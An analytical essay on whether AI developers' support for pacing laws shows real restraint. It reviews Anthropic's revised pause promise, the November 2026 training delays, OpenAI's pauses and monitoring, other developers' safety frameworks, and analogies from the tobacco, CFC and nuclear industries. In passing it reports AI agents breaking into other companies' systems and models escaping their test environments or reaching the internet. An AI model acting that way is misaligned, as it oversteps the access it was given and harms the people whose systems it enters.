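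Which rules bind a developer hardest depends on its business. If one company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and another uses 35%, a cap of 40% restricts only the first, and the second can support it without giving anything up. A waiting period is hardest on the company whose new models help its researchers most. Liability for what AI agents do on their own is most expensive for a company whose agents have already broken into other people's systems. The more a rule burdens a developer, the more its support for that rule should count.

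Private lobbying is probably the best test of the cynical readings, because a company that wants credit for supporting rules has no reason to feign support in private. Bores cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. But a company may also oppose a strong bill because the bill is flawed, and the amendments it requests usually show which reason applies. A company trying to fix the bill might object to a vague definition of recursive self-improvement and offer a clearer one that covers as much. Requests for a later starting date, a smaller fine and an exemption that fits the company's own products are attempts to avoid the bill's requirements.

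The last test is whether a developer supports the same clauses both when it is behind and when it leads, which can't be known until developers change places. A company that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader, and a leader may like a rule that preserves its lead. Support from both positions is therefore much less ambiguous than support from only one. Musk signed the 2023 letter when he had no frontier developer of his own. His support for pacing in September 2026 would be more convincing if he repeated it, with a specific number, in a month when his own company had the best model.

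## What developers have done when restraint was costly

In November 2026, when Anthropic was at or near the front of the field, Amodei backed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Musk has yet to do the same. In September 2023, when Anthropic was a small company chasing OpenAI, it had instead promised to pause by itself if its safeguards weren't ready. It withdrew most of that promise in February 2026.

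### Anthropic's promise to pause

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The policy assigned a set of safeguards to each capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

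In the May 2025 version, Anthropic explained what this meant for the level it called ASL-3. Security at that level had to stop criminals and terrorist groups from stealing a model's weights, but not a state that had specifically targeted the company. If a model needed this security and Anthropic couldn't provide it, the company would "pause training" of anything equally capable until it could. As a last resort, it would delete the weights.

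Even then, the promise had exceptions. The chief executive and one other officer could approve interim measures instead, and Anthropic expected that stronger restrictions would "rarely be necessary". A footnote also let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was endangering the world by going ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

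Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy on 24 February. The table compares the May 2025 text with the July 2026 text.

| | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses training at that level of capability | Anthropic carries out its own plan, and can't commit to the stricter industry-wide recommendations alone |
| If rivals are careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, as an exception | The stricter recommendations don't bind Anthropic |
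| If rivals are careful | No change | Anthropic commits to staying in line with the stricter recommendations |
| Status of safety goals | Required safeguards | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on, for the most part |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

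Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so it could have made that last argument when it made the promise. Since then, the chance that it would have to keep the promise seems to have grown. A sceptic can fairly say that the company dropped a burdensome promise just before it would have had to act on it. A defender can answer that the company no longer expected to keep the promise, so leaving it in place was misleading people and it was more honest to say so. Both should agree that Anthropic had already written into its own policy that it wouldn't follow the strictest standards alone, so we don't have to infer this from its support for a law.

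California's SB 53 probably wasn't the main reason. The law, which can make a company liable for breaking its published framework, had taken effect the month before, but Anthropic says it handles the law's requirements in separate documents.

Anthropic can also easily change the policy again, which makes it a weaker constraint. The company lists nine versions since 2023, five of them between late February and early July 2026.

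The importance of the new wording became clearer in the autumn. A company meets the policy's threshold for AI that automates research if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress. By late November Anthropic had said that it met this threshold, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

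At that point, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, that neither malicious insiders nor even attackers backed by a leading state could steal or misuse them to cause one, and that its safeguards bind even the chief executive.

Anthropic's own plan is less demanding. The company will log all its critical development work, use AI to search the logs for trouble, test its models' alignment, research better security, and publish reports for an outsider to review. These steps are useful, but none requires the company to wait. The 2025 policy described a training pause only for ASL-3, so we can't tell whether that policy would have stopped Anthropic in November.

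### Mythos, and a conditional offer

Anthropic's clearest act of restraint in the first half of 2026 was to restrict access to a product, Claude Mythos, which it revealed on 7 April. Axios reported that the model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first. On 9 June, nine weeks later, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

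Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales by holding Mythos back as a precaution. The sacrifice was probably smaller than it looks, because few customers could have bought an equivalent model elsewhere. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. Restricting outside access also doesn't slow a company's own research. The episode is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic will delay releasing a product it considers dangerous, but it provides little evidence about whether the company would delay developing the next model.

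In June the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, published the essay in which it says it expects to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same. According to Felstead, who quotes the essay, several well-resourced developers "in multiple countries" would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. The Institute writes that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not give society the time to deliberate that it now lacks.

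These conditions are sensible, but they also mean the offer has required no sacrifice from Anthropic so far. No system exists that could verify a pause in both the United States and China, and until one does, Anthropic can keep its word while training as fast as it likes. The offer is still worth having on record because a rival that stopped training and opened its logs could hold Anthropic to it.

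### The steps of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced voluntary measures by Anthropic alongside his proposals for legislation. They included a six-week delay to pretraining the next generation of models and a separate pause in releases with no fixed length. Some news reports confused the two. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

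| Step | What Anthropic gives up | How it could reverse the step |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining moves from November to January at the earliest | At least six weeks on its next generation | It can start in January, but can't recover the lost weeks |
| No general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers (programs that screen for harmful requests) improve | Sales from delayed launches | By deciding the classifiers are good enough |
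| Limited internal use of one frontier model during further testing | Some research speed | By lifting the limit |
| A 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Two weeks' use of each such model in capabilities research | At any time |
| More than 100 extra staff move to safety and security | The models they would have built | By moving them back, which takes longer |

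The pretraining delay is the strongest evidence in the table, because Anthropic had already lost some of that time when Amodei announced it. The 14-day wait may not have delayed anything yet, because it starts only when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, and Anthropic presumably decides which models do. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Amodei says the company hopes to formalise them over time.

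Limiting a model's internal use is the step most like pacing, because it holds back the company's own researchers. This example would be more informative if Anthropic had said how long the limit lasted.

Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, according to Fortune (2026). It later moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that train and run its models, and the November group includes some of the most senior people in that work. Altogether, it has moved nearly 300 people, or about 5% of its staff, based on the total of about 5,400 implied by the LinkedIn-based count of July's signers. Anthropic would have paid their salaries anyway, but it has given up the improvements they would have made, which a company in a race badly needs.

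Some of the work was overdue. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic was right to look, but it had been developing some of the world's most capable models on systems with those flaws.

Amodei says no safety or security incident caused the pretraining delay, nor any credible concern that one had happened. But Anthropic was under pressure when it acted. The delay followed a summer in which models from several developers, including Anthropic, had escaped their test environments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company was under attack from former allies. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

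### Fourteen days alone, sixty or ninety together

Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require of the industry. This is a rough measure of how much restraint the company will accept if its rivals do not do the same.

Häggström calculates that this gains little time. He assumes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that nothing else progresses during each wait. Waiting 14 days per generation would then delay that point by 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months. He thinks Amodei has no excuse for the difference, and argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

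That principle is hard to reject if one accepts its premise, but Amodei doesn't. He thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, and that falling behind careless ones would raise it. If so, a 60-day wait by Anthropic alone might do harm, but he would still need to explain why 14 days is about right and 30 is too many. He says the period may grow. A public schedule for lengthening it would show more about Anthropic's intentions than its initial length does.

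*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, offers investors' demand for new models as a simpler explanation for the short wait.

### What investors made of it

Anthropic took on new investors in November, when its stock-market listing raised a record $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Karpf noted that the company had boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion before the listing. People who bought shares on that basis might dislike a delay.

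They didn't seem to. A week earlier, the shares had fallen below their offer price of $83. On the morning of the announcement, they rose about 8%, to $98.85. At $83 each, $81 billion is a little under a billion shares, so those shares alone gained about $7 billion that morning.

One morning's trading is weak evidence of why people bought. The price was already recovering, and Nolan reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company hasn't confirmed. Some investors may also have thought that a safer company would have an easier time with the new Congress, or that only a company comfortably ahead would volunteer to wait.

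If the delay itself caused the rise, however, the announcement is a much weaker signal, because a developer that cared only about its share price would also want to make it. In the earlier example, a delay that 40% of unrestrained developers would accept moved the estimate only from 57% to 52%. But Anthropic's motives should be judged by the loss it expected, and less than two weeks after a shaky listing, its executives could easily have feared a fall in the share price. If shares now rise whenever a developer slows down, the next delay will be weaker evidence of a developer's motives than this one.

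Nobody knows how long a delay investors would tolerate. A six-week delay is compatible with almost any forecast of long-run profits, unlike a delay of a year. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a long halt at one large developer could frighten shareholders of all of them.

### The bill that leaked

Anthropic's lobbying fits its public statements less well. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the leading bill already before Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) gives the details and the company's reply. Six weeks later, Amodei published his five principles.

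| Question | Draft that leaked in October | Amodei's essay in November |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate models? | Evaluators need no licence | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
| When may the government block a model? | After showing a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | When the model poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure |
| What happens to state laws? | The federal law overrides some of them | States may go further in most areas |

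With the court requirement, a government that had no other power to intervene could have stopped very little, because evidence that a catastrophe is imminent tends to arrive late. A model that might become dangerous after three more months of training wouldn't qualify.

Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. By the end of November, its public position had moved closer to that of its critics on all three questions. The most charitable explanation is that the company drafted something it thought a Republican Congress might pass, then asked for more after voters elected a Democratic one. A less charitable explanation is that the October text shows what Anthropic wanted when it didn't expect public scrutiny.

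Anthropic deserves some credit for changing course. But it has since published an essay, which commits it to less than statutory language would. The useful comparison will be between Amodei's principles and the next legislative draft the company gives to a congressional office.

CyberScoop reports that Amodei told readers in November he was open to limits on research compute but more "enthusiastic" about blocking models whose safeguards lag, because that gives companies a reason to build safer technology. The argument is a good one, but a company confident in its own safety work would also expect such a rule to restrict its rivals first.

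### Campaign money and an earlier Californian bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53, in August 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened its enforcement, got many of them, and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, without endorsing the bill. Musk supported it. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Because the bill had a real chance of becoming law, these positions are better evidence of developers' views than most of the statements about federal limits since.

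Political donations support the same conclusion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposed strict state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta has funded its own campaign groups to support industry-friendly candidates. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

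Brockman gave his own money, so his donation isn't quite OpenAI's conduct. He also gave it before the Hugging Face break-in, and may have changed his mind since. On the day Amodei published his November essay, Brockman and Altman signed one that asked for limits on AI. If Brockman funds the same kind of campaign in 2028, it will be hard to take the essay he signed seriously.

Anthropic's donation to help elect people who would regulate every developer was small for the company, at about 0.025% of what its listing raised nine months later. The timing is more interesting than the amount, because within the same month Anthropic also withdrew most of its promise to pause alone. A company that thinks restraint is useless unless its rivals join in would do both, though critics can call that hypocrisy.

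### OpenAI stops after accidents

OpenAI has halted work more often than Anthropic has in 2026, each time after something had gone wrong. It paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs in July. Altman said the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. By early September the company had installed monitoring that alerts its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

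Later that month it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model reached the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Parrack estimates that accidents have delayed the company by weeks to months in total, which may well be more time than Anthropic has given up voluntarily.

The pauses are still weaker evidence of restraint, because even a reckless company might stop for a while after its software had broken into someone else's. They do show that OpenAI can stop, since it could still set its own pace in July after losing control of its systems. But the company hasn't shown that it will stop in response to a warning, before any damage is done.

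The automatic pause may be the most important of these measures because nobody has to decide, with a launch approaching, whether an alert is serious enough to justify pausing. It is a small commitment, and it would be stronger if someone outside OpenAI had to approve any change to the 30 minutes.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to loosen its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the change to its requirements, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the danger. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

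These conditions are stricter than critics of the clause sometimes acknowledge, but the last one still permits weak safeguards. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a careless rival releases a model at 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with a similar clause would then see two competitors at 3 or below and could lower its own standards too. The requirement not to add to the danger should prevent this, but each company judges for itself whether it is adding to the danger, and each can reason that the harm is coming anyway.

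Altman's statements have changed considerably in a few months. After the July breach he said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden" against the new capabilities. In September he agreed with Amodei within a day. In November he and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. None of these statements has required OpenAI to give anything up, and evolving limits can be raised whenever the models improve. Lotz reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's own delays show that it will accept that disadvantage after an accident.

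### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, makes the same point as Anthropic's new policy. It describes the company's safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if every relevant developer provided similar protection. It adds that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others do. So three leading developers had said in writing, in most cases before anyone asked them to support a law, that their safety measures depend partly on their competitors.

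Hassabis supported Amodei's September essay with reservations. Constantin reports that on 29 November, the day before Amodei asked for a limit on recursive self-improvement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. A company can use a technique and still want a limit on it, but Google DeepMind was advertising what the proposed waiting period would slow, which suggests that it didn't expect to have to stop soon.

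Meta's policy also depends on what other companies do, though less obviously. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophes if it couldn't reduce the risk. Meta would therefore have to stop if it reached such a capability first, but arguably not if a competitor had already released a model that could do the same harm, because Meta's model would no longer enable that harm uniquely.

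Parekh doesn't list Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, among the chief executives who agreed or disagreed with Amodei in September. Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' statement in July, so opinion inside the company is presumably divided.

Musk has the longest record of asking for limits, since the letter of March 2023, but has given up the least for them. When he backed SB 1047 in August 2024, his company xAI was behind the leading developers and would have gained from anything that slowed them. That summer, xAI was assembling a data centre of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, and it boasted of finishing in 122 days.

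## Industries that asked to be regulated

No AI developer has yet had to obey a limit on the pace of development that it asked for. People in some older industries got the rules they wanted, so we can compare what they did before the rules with what happened once everyone had to comply.

### Hockey helmets

In 1969 a blow from a hockey stick fractured the skull of Teddy Green, who played for the Boston Bruins. *Newsweek* then looked into why so few players wore helmets. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes a player who thought it foolish not to wear one but went without "because the other guys don't". The player said nobody would mind if the league made them all wear helmets. Green's teammate Don Awrey was so shaken that he announced he would start wearing one, but Schelling notes that television viewers in Boston could see he hadn't.

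Many hockey players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, while others were vain or feared ridicule. If a helmet slows a player even slightly, he gains by taking it off whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If he fears only ridicule, he will wear one once most of the others do, as in an assurance game. A rule can also remove the ridicule directly. Schelling points out that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, investors might see a delay as a sign of weakness if one developer chose it, but not if the law required it of all developers.

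About 70% of National Hockey League players already wore helmets in the season before the league made them compulsory in 1979, according to Puck Junk's *Helmet Holdouts* (2019). They did so without being forced to, so the disadvantage of wearing one can't have been very large. Yet people usually describe hockey helmets as a pure prisoner's dilemma. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) says that players left to themselves "invariably skate without helmets" but almost always favour a rule in secret ballots. The first claim is wrong, and the column cites no particular ballot for the second.

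The 1979 rule was mandatory only for newcomers. Anyone who had signed a first professional contract before June of that year could opt out by signing a waiver. In 2013, after surveying its members, the players' union backed a similar rule requiring visors for players with fewer than 25 games in the league, according to NHLPA's *Players One Step Closer to Approving Grandfather Use of Visors*. Veterans give up nothing by supporting such a rule, so their support reveals little. The same would be true of a leading AI developer's support for a law that exempted it.

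Schelling also asks how many people must hold back before they gain by it, even if everyone else carries on. Suppose each of five developers can slow down, giving up 1 but making the world safer by an amount worth 0.4 to each of the five. A developer that slows down alone is 0.6 worse off. If three slow down together, each is 0.2 better off, although the other two gain 1.2 each. A law covering only those three would therefore still benefit them. Whaling can be different, because if enough outsiders hunt without limit, whalers who hold back won't gain by it, however many of them do so. A national limit on AI would be more like whaling if Chinese developers quickly took the place of American ones.

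### Cigarette companies leave television

In 1969 American cigarette companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio. By then, their commercials were also helping their opponents, because since July 1967 the Federal Communications Commission had required stations that ran cigarette commercials to broadcast anti-smoking messages too, free of charge if necessary. *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking* (Lewit, Coate and Grossman, 1981) puts the value of the messages aired in 1970 at $75 million, about a third of the value of the commercials.

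The commercials mostly persuaded smokers to change brands, so the companies would have lost little if they had all stopped, but a company that stopped alone would have lost customers to the rest. Judge J. Skelly Wright described this problem in his dissent in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), in which radio stations challenged the eventual ban in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The companies had adopted a voluntary advertising code in the 1960s, with fines of up to $100,000, but it was hard to enforce, according to EBSCO.

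On 22 July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that all nine manufacturers would stop advertising on television and radio at the end of the year if broadcasters agreed, and by September 1970 if they didn't. Time's *Tobacco* reported that the companies asked for an antitrust exemption, because broadcasters stood to lose about $225 million a year and might sue them for collusion. Congress instead banned the commercials from 2 January 1971, which made an exemption unnecessary. A chairman of the FTC later recommended the same solution for another tobacco deal.

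The companies got more than they had asked for. The same Act delayed federal action on health warnings in advertisements and barred states from regulating cigarette advertising more strictly. It also led to the removal of most anti-smoking messages, because stations no longer had cigarette commercials to balance. Doron's *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* cites a 1968 report by a Wall Street firm estimating that, if the companies had left the air, earnings per share that year would have been about 25% higher at R. J. Reynolds and more than 60% higher at two smaller companies.

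The cigarette industry's advertising spending fell by $80 million in 1971. Doron puts the profit on a packet at about 1.5 cents. Americans smoked nearly 27 billion packets in 1970, so the industry's profit would have been roughly $400 million, and the saving about a fifth of that.

Economists disagree about how much the companies gained in the longer run. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found that the ban reduced competition among them. Iwasaki and Tremblay (2009), in *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*, report that Eckard also found higher profits, as did one study of share prices, but that two later ones did not. They compared what the industry spent each year from 1963 to 2002 with the least it could have spent to achieve the same sales. They found that the industry wasted less after the ban, and concluded that the law had coordinated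 the companies' advertising for them.

The saving may not have lasted. Doron says advertising spending stayed well below its earlier average for years, but Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, says it passed its old level within five years. If Qi is right, the companies had mostly moved their competition from television to other media. Under a research cap, AI developers might similarly shift to competing to buy start-ups.

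The ban's effect on smoking is also unclear. According to Lewit and colleagues, the economist James Hamilton found in 1972 that the anti-smoking messages had reduced smoking and that the ban may have increased it by taking them off the air. Wright made the same argument from national sales, which fell in 1968 and 1969 and then recovered, but he dated the end of the commercials to January 1970, a year too early. Both the commercials and the messages were still running in 1970, so the ban can't have caused that year's 1.4% rise in sales. Doron compares a fall in smoking per person before the ban with a rise in total sales after it, but population growth explains part of that rise.

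Lewit and colleagues studied 5,308 young people aged 12 to 17. Among those interviewed before the anti-smoking messages began, 14.6% smoked, compared with 12.4% of those interviewed while the messages were running. After allowing for prices and family background, they concluded that the messages had worked and that the advertising ban was probably no more or less effective. Tremblay and Tremblay argue in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* that the ban reduced smoking because less competition meant higher prices. If so, the loss of competition that may have enriched the companies also benefited the public.

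The cigarette case shows that a law can make competitors stop a practice that none of them would stop alone, and that an industry may ask for such a law without caring about the people its products harm. The FCC was already threatening to ban the commercials when the companies made their offer. According to *Inhaling Democracy*, West German manufacturers were prepared to do much the same in 1969 if pressure for legislation became too great.

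### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before scientists learned that they damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful, but DuPont itself would judge the evidence. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, says the company set up a group to lobby against regulation in 1980 and suspended its research on substitutes after Ronald Reagan became president, because it no longer expected political pressure.

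In 1986 DuPont changed sides and supported worldwide limits on CFC production. It made 20–25% of the world's CFCs, according to Environmental Research Foundation's *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #3* (1986). If it had stopped alone, it would have removed at most a quarter of the supply. Competitors could have replaced much of that, since the patents had expired in the 1940s (Smith, *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, 1998). According to the *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986), neither the market nor regulation had given anyone enough incentive to sell the substitutes. Customers had little reason to pay extra for a safer chemical while they could still buy the old one.

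*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) emphasises DuPont's commercial interests, but also gives weight to the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and a treaty would create a better market for the chemicals that replaced them. A limit on CFCs could even make them more profitable for a while. Suppose a company sells 100 tonnes at a profit of $100 a tonne. If a quota cuts its sales to 80 tonnes but scarcity raises the profit to $200 a tonne, its total profit rises from $10,000 to $16,000. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, cites a DuPont manager who said that companies in this industry make their money at the beginning and end of a product's life.

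DuPont executive Joseph Glas argued in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's position followed the science. The events of March 1988 partly support him. Early that month, DuPont told three senators that the evidence didn't justify ending production. A panel of scientists assembled by NASA then published new findings on ozone loss, and before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its commercial interests can hardly have changed in three weeks, so the science probably affected the timing.

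But governments had already agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and Congress was considering going further. DuPont was keeping its 1975 promise when the law was already shrinking the market for every producer. Even then, it gave no timetable at first, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. An AI developer that promises to stop once its models become too dangerous, but keeps the right to decide when that is, could also take 13 years to act.

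The Protocol took effect in 1989. Governments soon tightened it, and rich countries ended nearly all production of CFCs by 1996. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so they risked losing export markets. The Protocol is the best evidence from these industries that a rule can restrain competitors in many countries at once. It also shows how much companies can influence such a rule, since DuPont and the British company ICI helped shape their governments' negotiating positions, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005).

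### A code without penalties

The chemical industry also tried to regulate itself. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies lost public trust. Canadian companies started a programme called Responsible Care the following year. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to follow codes covering matters such as pollution and accident prevention. For many years the association didn't require outside audits or penalize members that ignored the codes.

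Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 American facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Companies had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could study both members and non-members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry.

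Members tended to be dirtier than other companies in their industries, and after the programme began they improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions were falling across the industry, so the association could truthfully say its members were polluting less. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably hadn't caused the fall.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for the possibility that the dirtier companies would have improved slowly anyway. Their 2013 study of the years 1988 to 2001 found that members' plants produced about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants owned by other companies. One possible reason is that joining gives a company much of the reputation for being responsible, even if the company changes nothing. The association later began requiring outside certification.

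The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 has a similar weakness, though it at least requires an auditor. If signatories report fewer incidents in 2027, that will be little evidence that the accord worked unless someone compares them with developers that didn't sign.

### Inspection by other operators

American nuclear operators were more successful at regulating themselves. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other companies, inspect and score every plant. Chief executives learn how their scores compare, and a poor score can raise a company's insurance premiums. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could close them all.

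INPO also had a government regulator behind it, and at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania it took the regulator to make the owner act. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant for years, but the owner changed too little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's directors for changes, and the company's top executives left the following year.

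American reactors became much safer and more reliable during the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Commission also tightened its rules in that period, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

As with American nuclear utilities in the 1980s, one AI developer's disaster could bring harsh regulation on the rest. But most of those utilities were local monopolies, so an operator could show a visiting engineer from another utility how it ran its reactor without losing customers. An AI developer that showed a competitor how it ran its systems could lose its lead.

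The table compares what each arrangement limited and how easily outsiders could check it.

| Arrangement | What someone had to observe | Who had to comply | What companies could still sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette advertising ban | Whether a commercial was on the air | Nine American manufacturers, and the broadcasters | The same cigarettes |
| Limits on CFCs | How much each country produced and traded | Producers in many countries, a few of them very large | Substitute chemicals |
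| Responsible Care | How a plant handled chemicals | Well over a hundred American companies | The same chemicals |
| INPO | How staff ran a reactor at a known site | About 50 American utilities | The same electricity |
| Limits on the pace of AI | What each large computing job is for | A few American developers, and several Chinese ones if the limit is to work worldwide | The models they already have |

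Anyone with a television could catch a cigarette company breaking the ban on TV advertising. CFC emissions are harder to spot, but they can be measured in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. A forbidden AI training experiment can't be detected this way, so an auditor depends on the company's own logs.

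A limit on CFCs also created demand for other chemicals that DuPont could make and that cooled refrigerators nearly as well. A developer under a research cap could keep selling its current models, but it would have no substitute for the advantage it hoped to get from the next one. Better safety technology might be the nearest equivalent to DuPont's new chemicals, if the law let developers with good safeguards move faster. Amodei's proposal to block only models whose safeguards lag would do this, and Anthropic might then profit from the rule much as DuPont did.

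Six companies held over 99% of the American cigarette market, so Congress could restrain nearly all the competition with one Act. The Montreal Protocol had to deal with foreign producers, but countries outside the treaty still had to ship their chemicals to customers. A Chinese AI developer, by contrast, can publish its model's weights online. Trade restrictions would therefore work better on the chips that developers need for research than on the models they produce.

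The cigarette companies and DuPont came to accept limits when the government was already preparing to impose some, but neither the president nor Congress was preparing to require pacing when Amodei asked for it in September 2026. AI companies had to worry about state laws and possible liability claims, but Amodei still had less reason than Cullman to offer a limit to avoid a worse one. That motive fits the statements developers made after the November elections better than those they made before.
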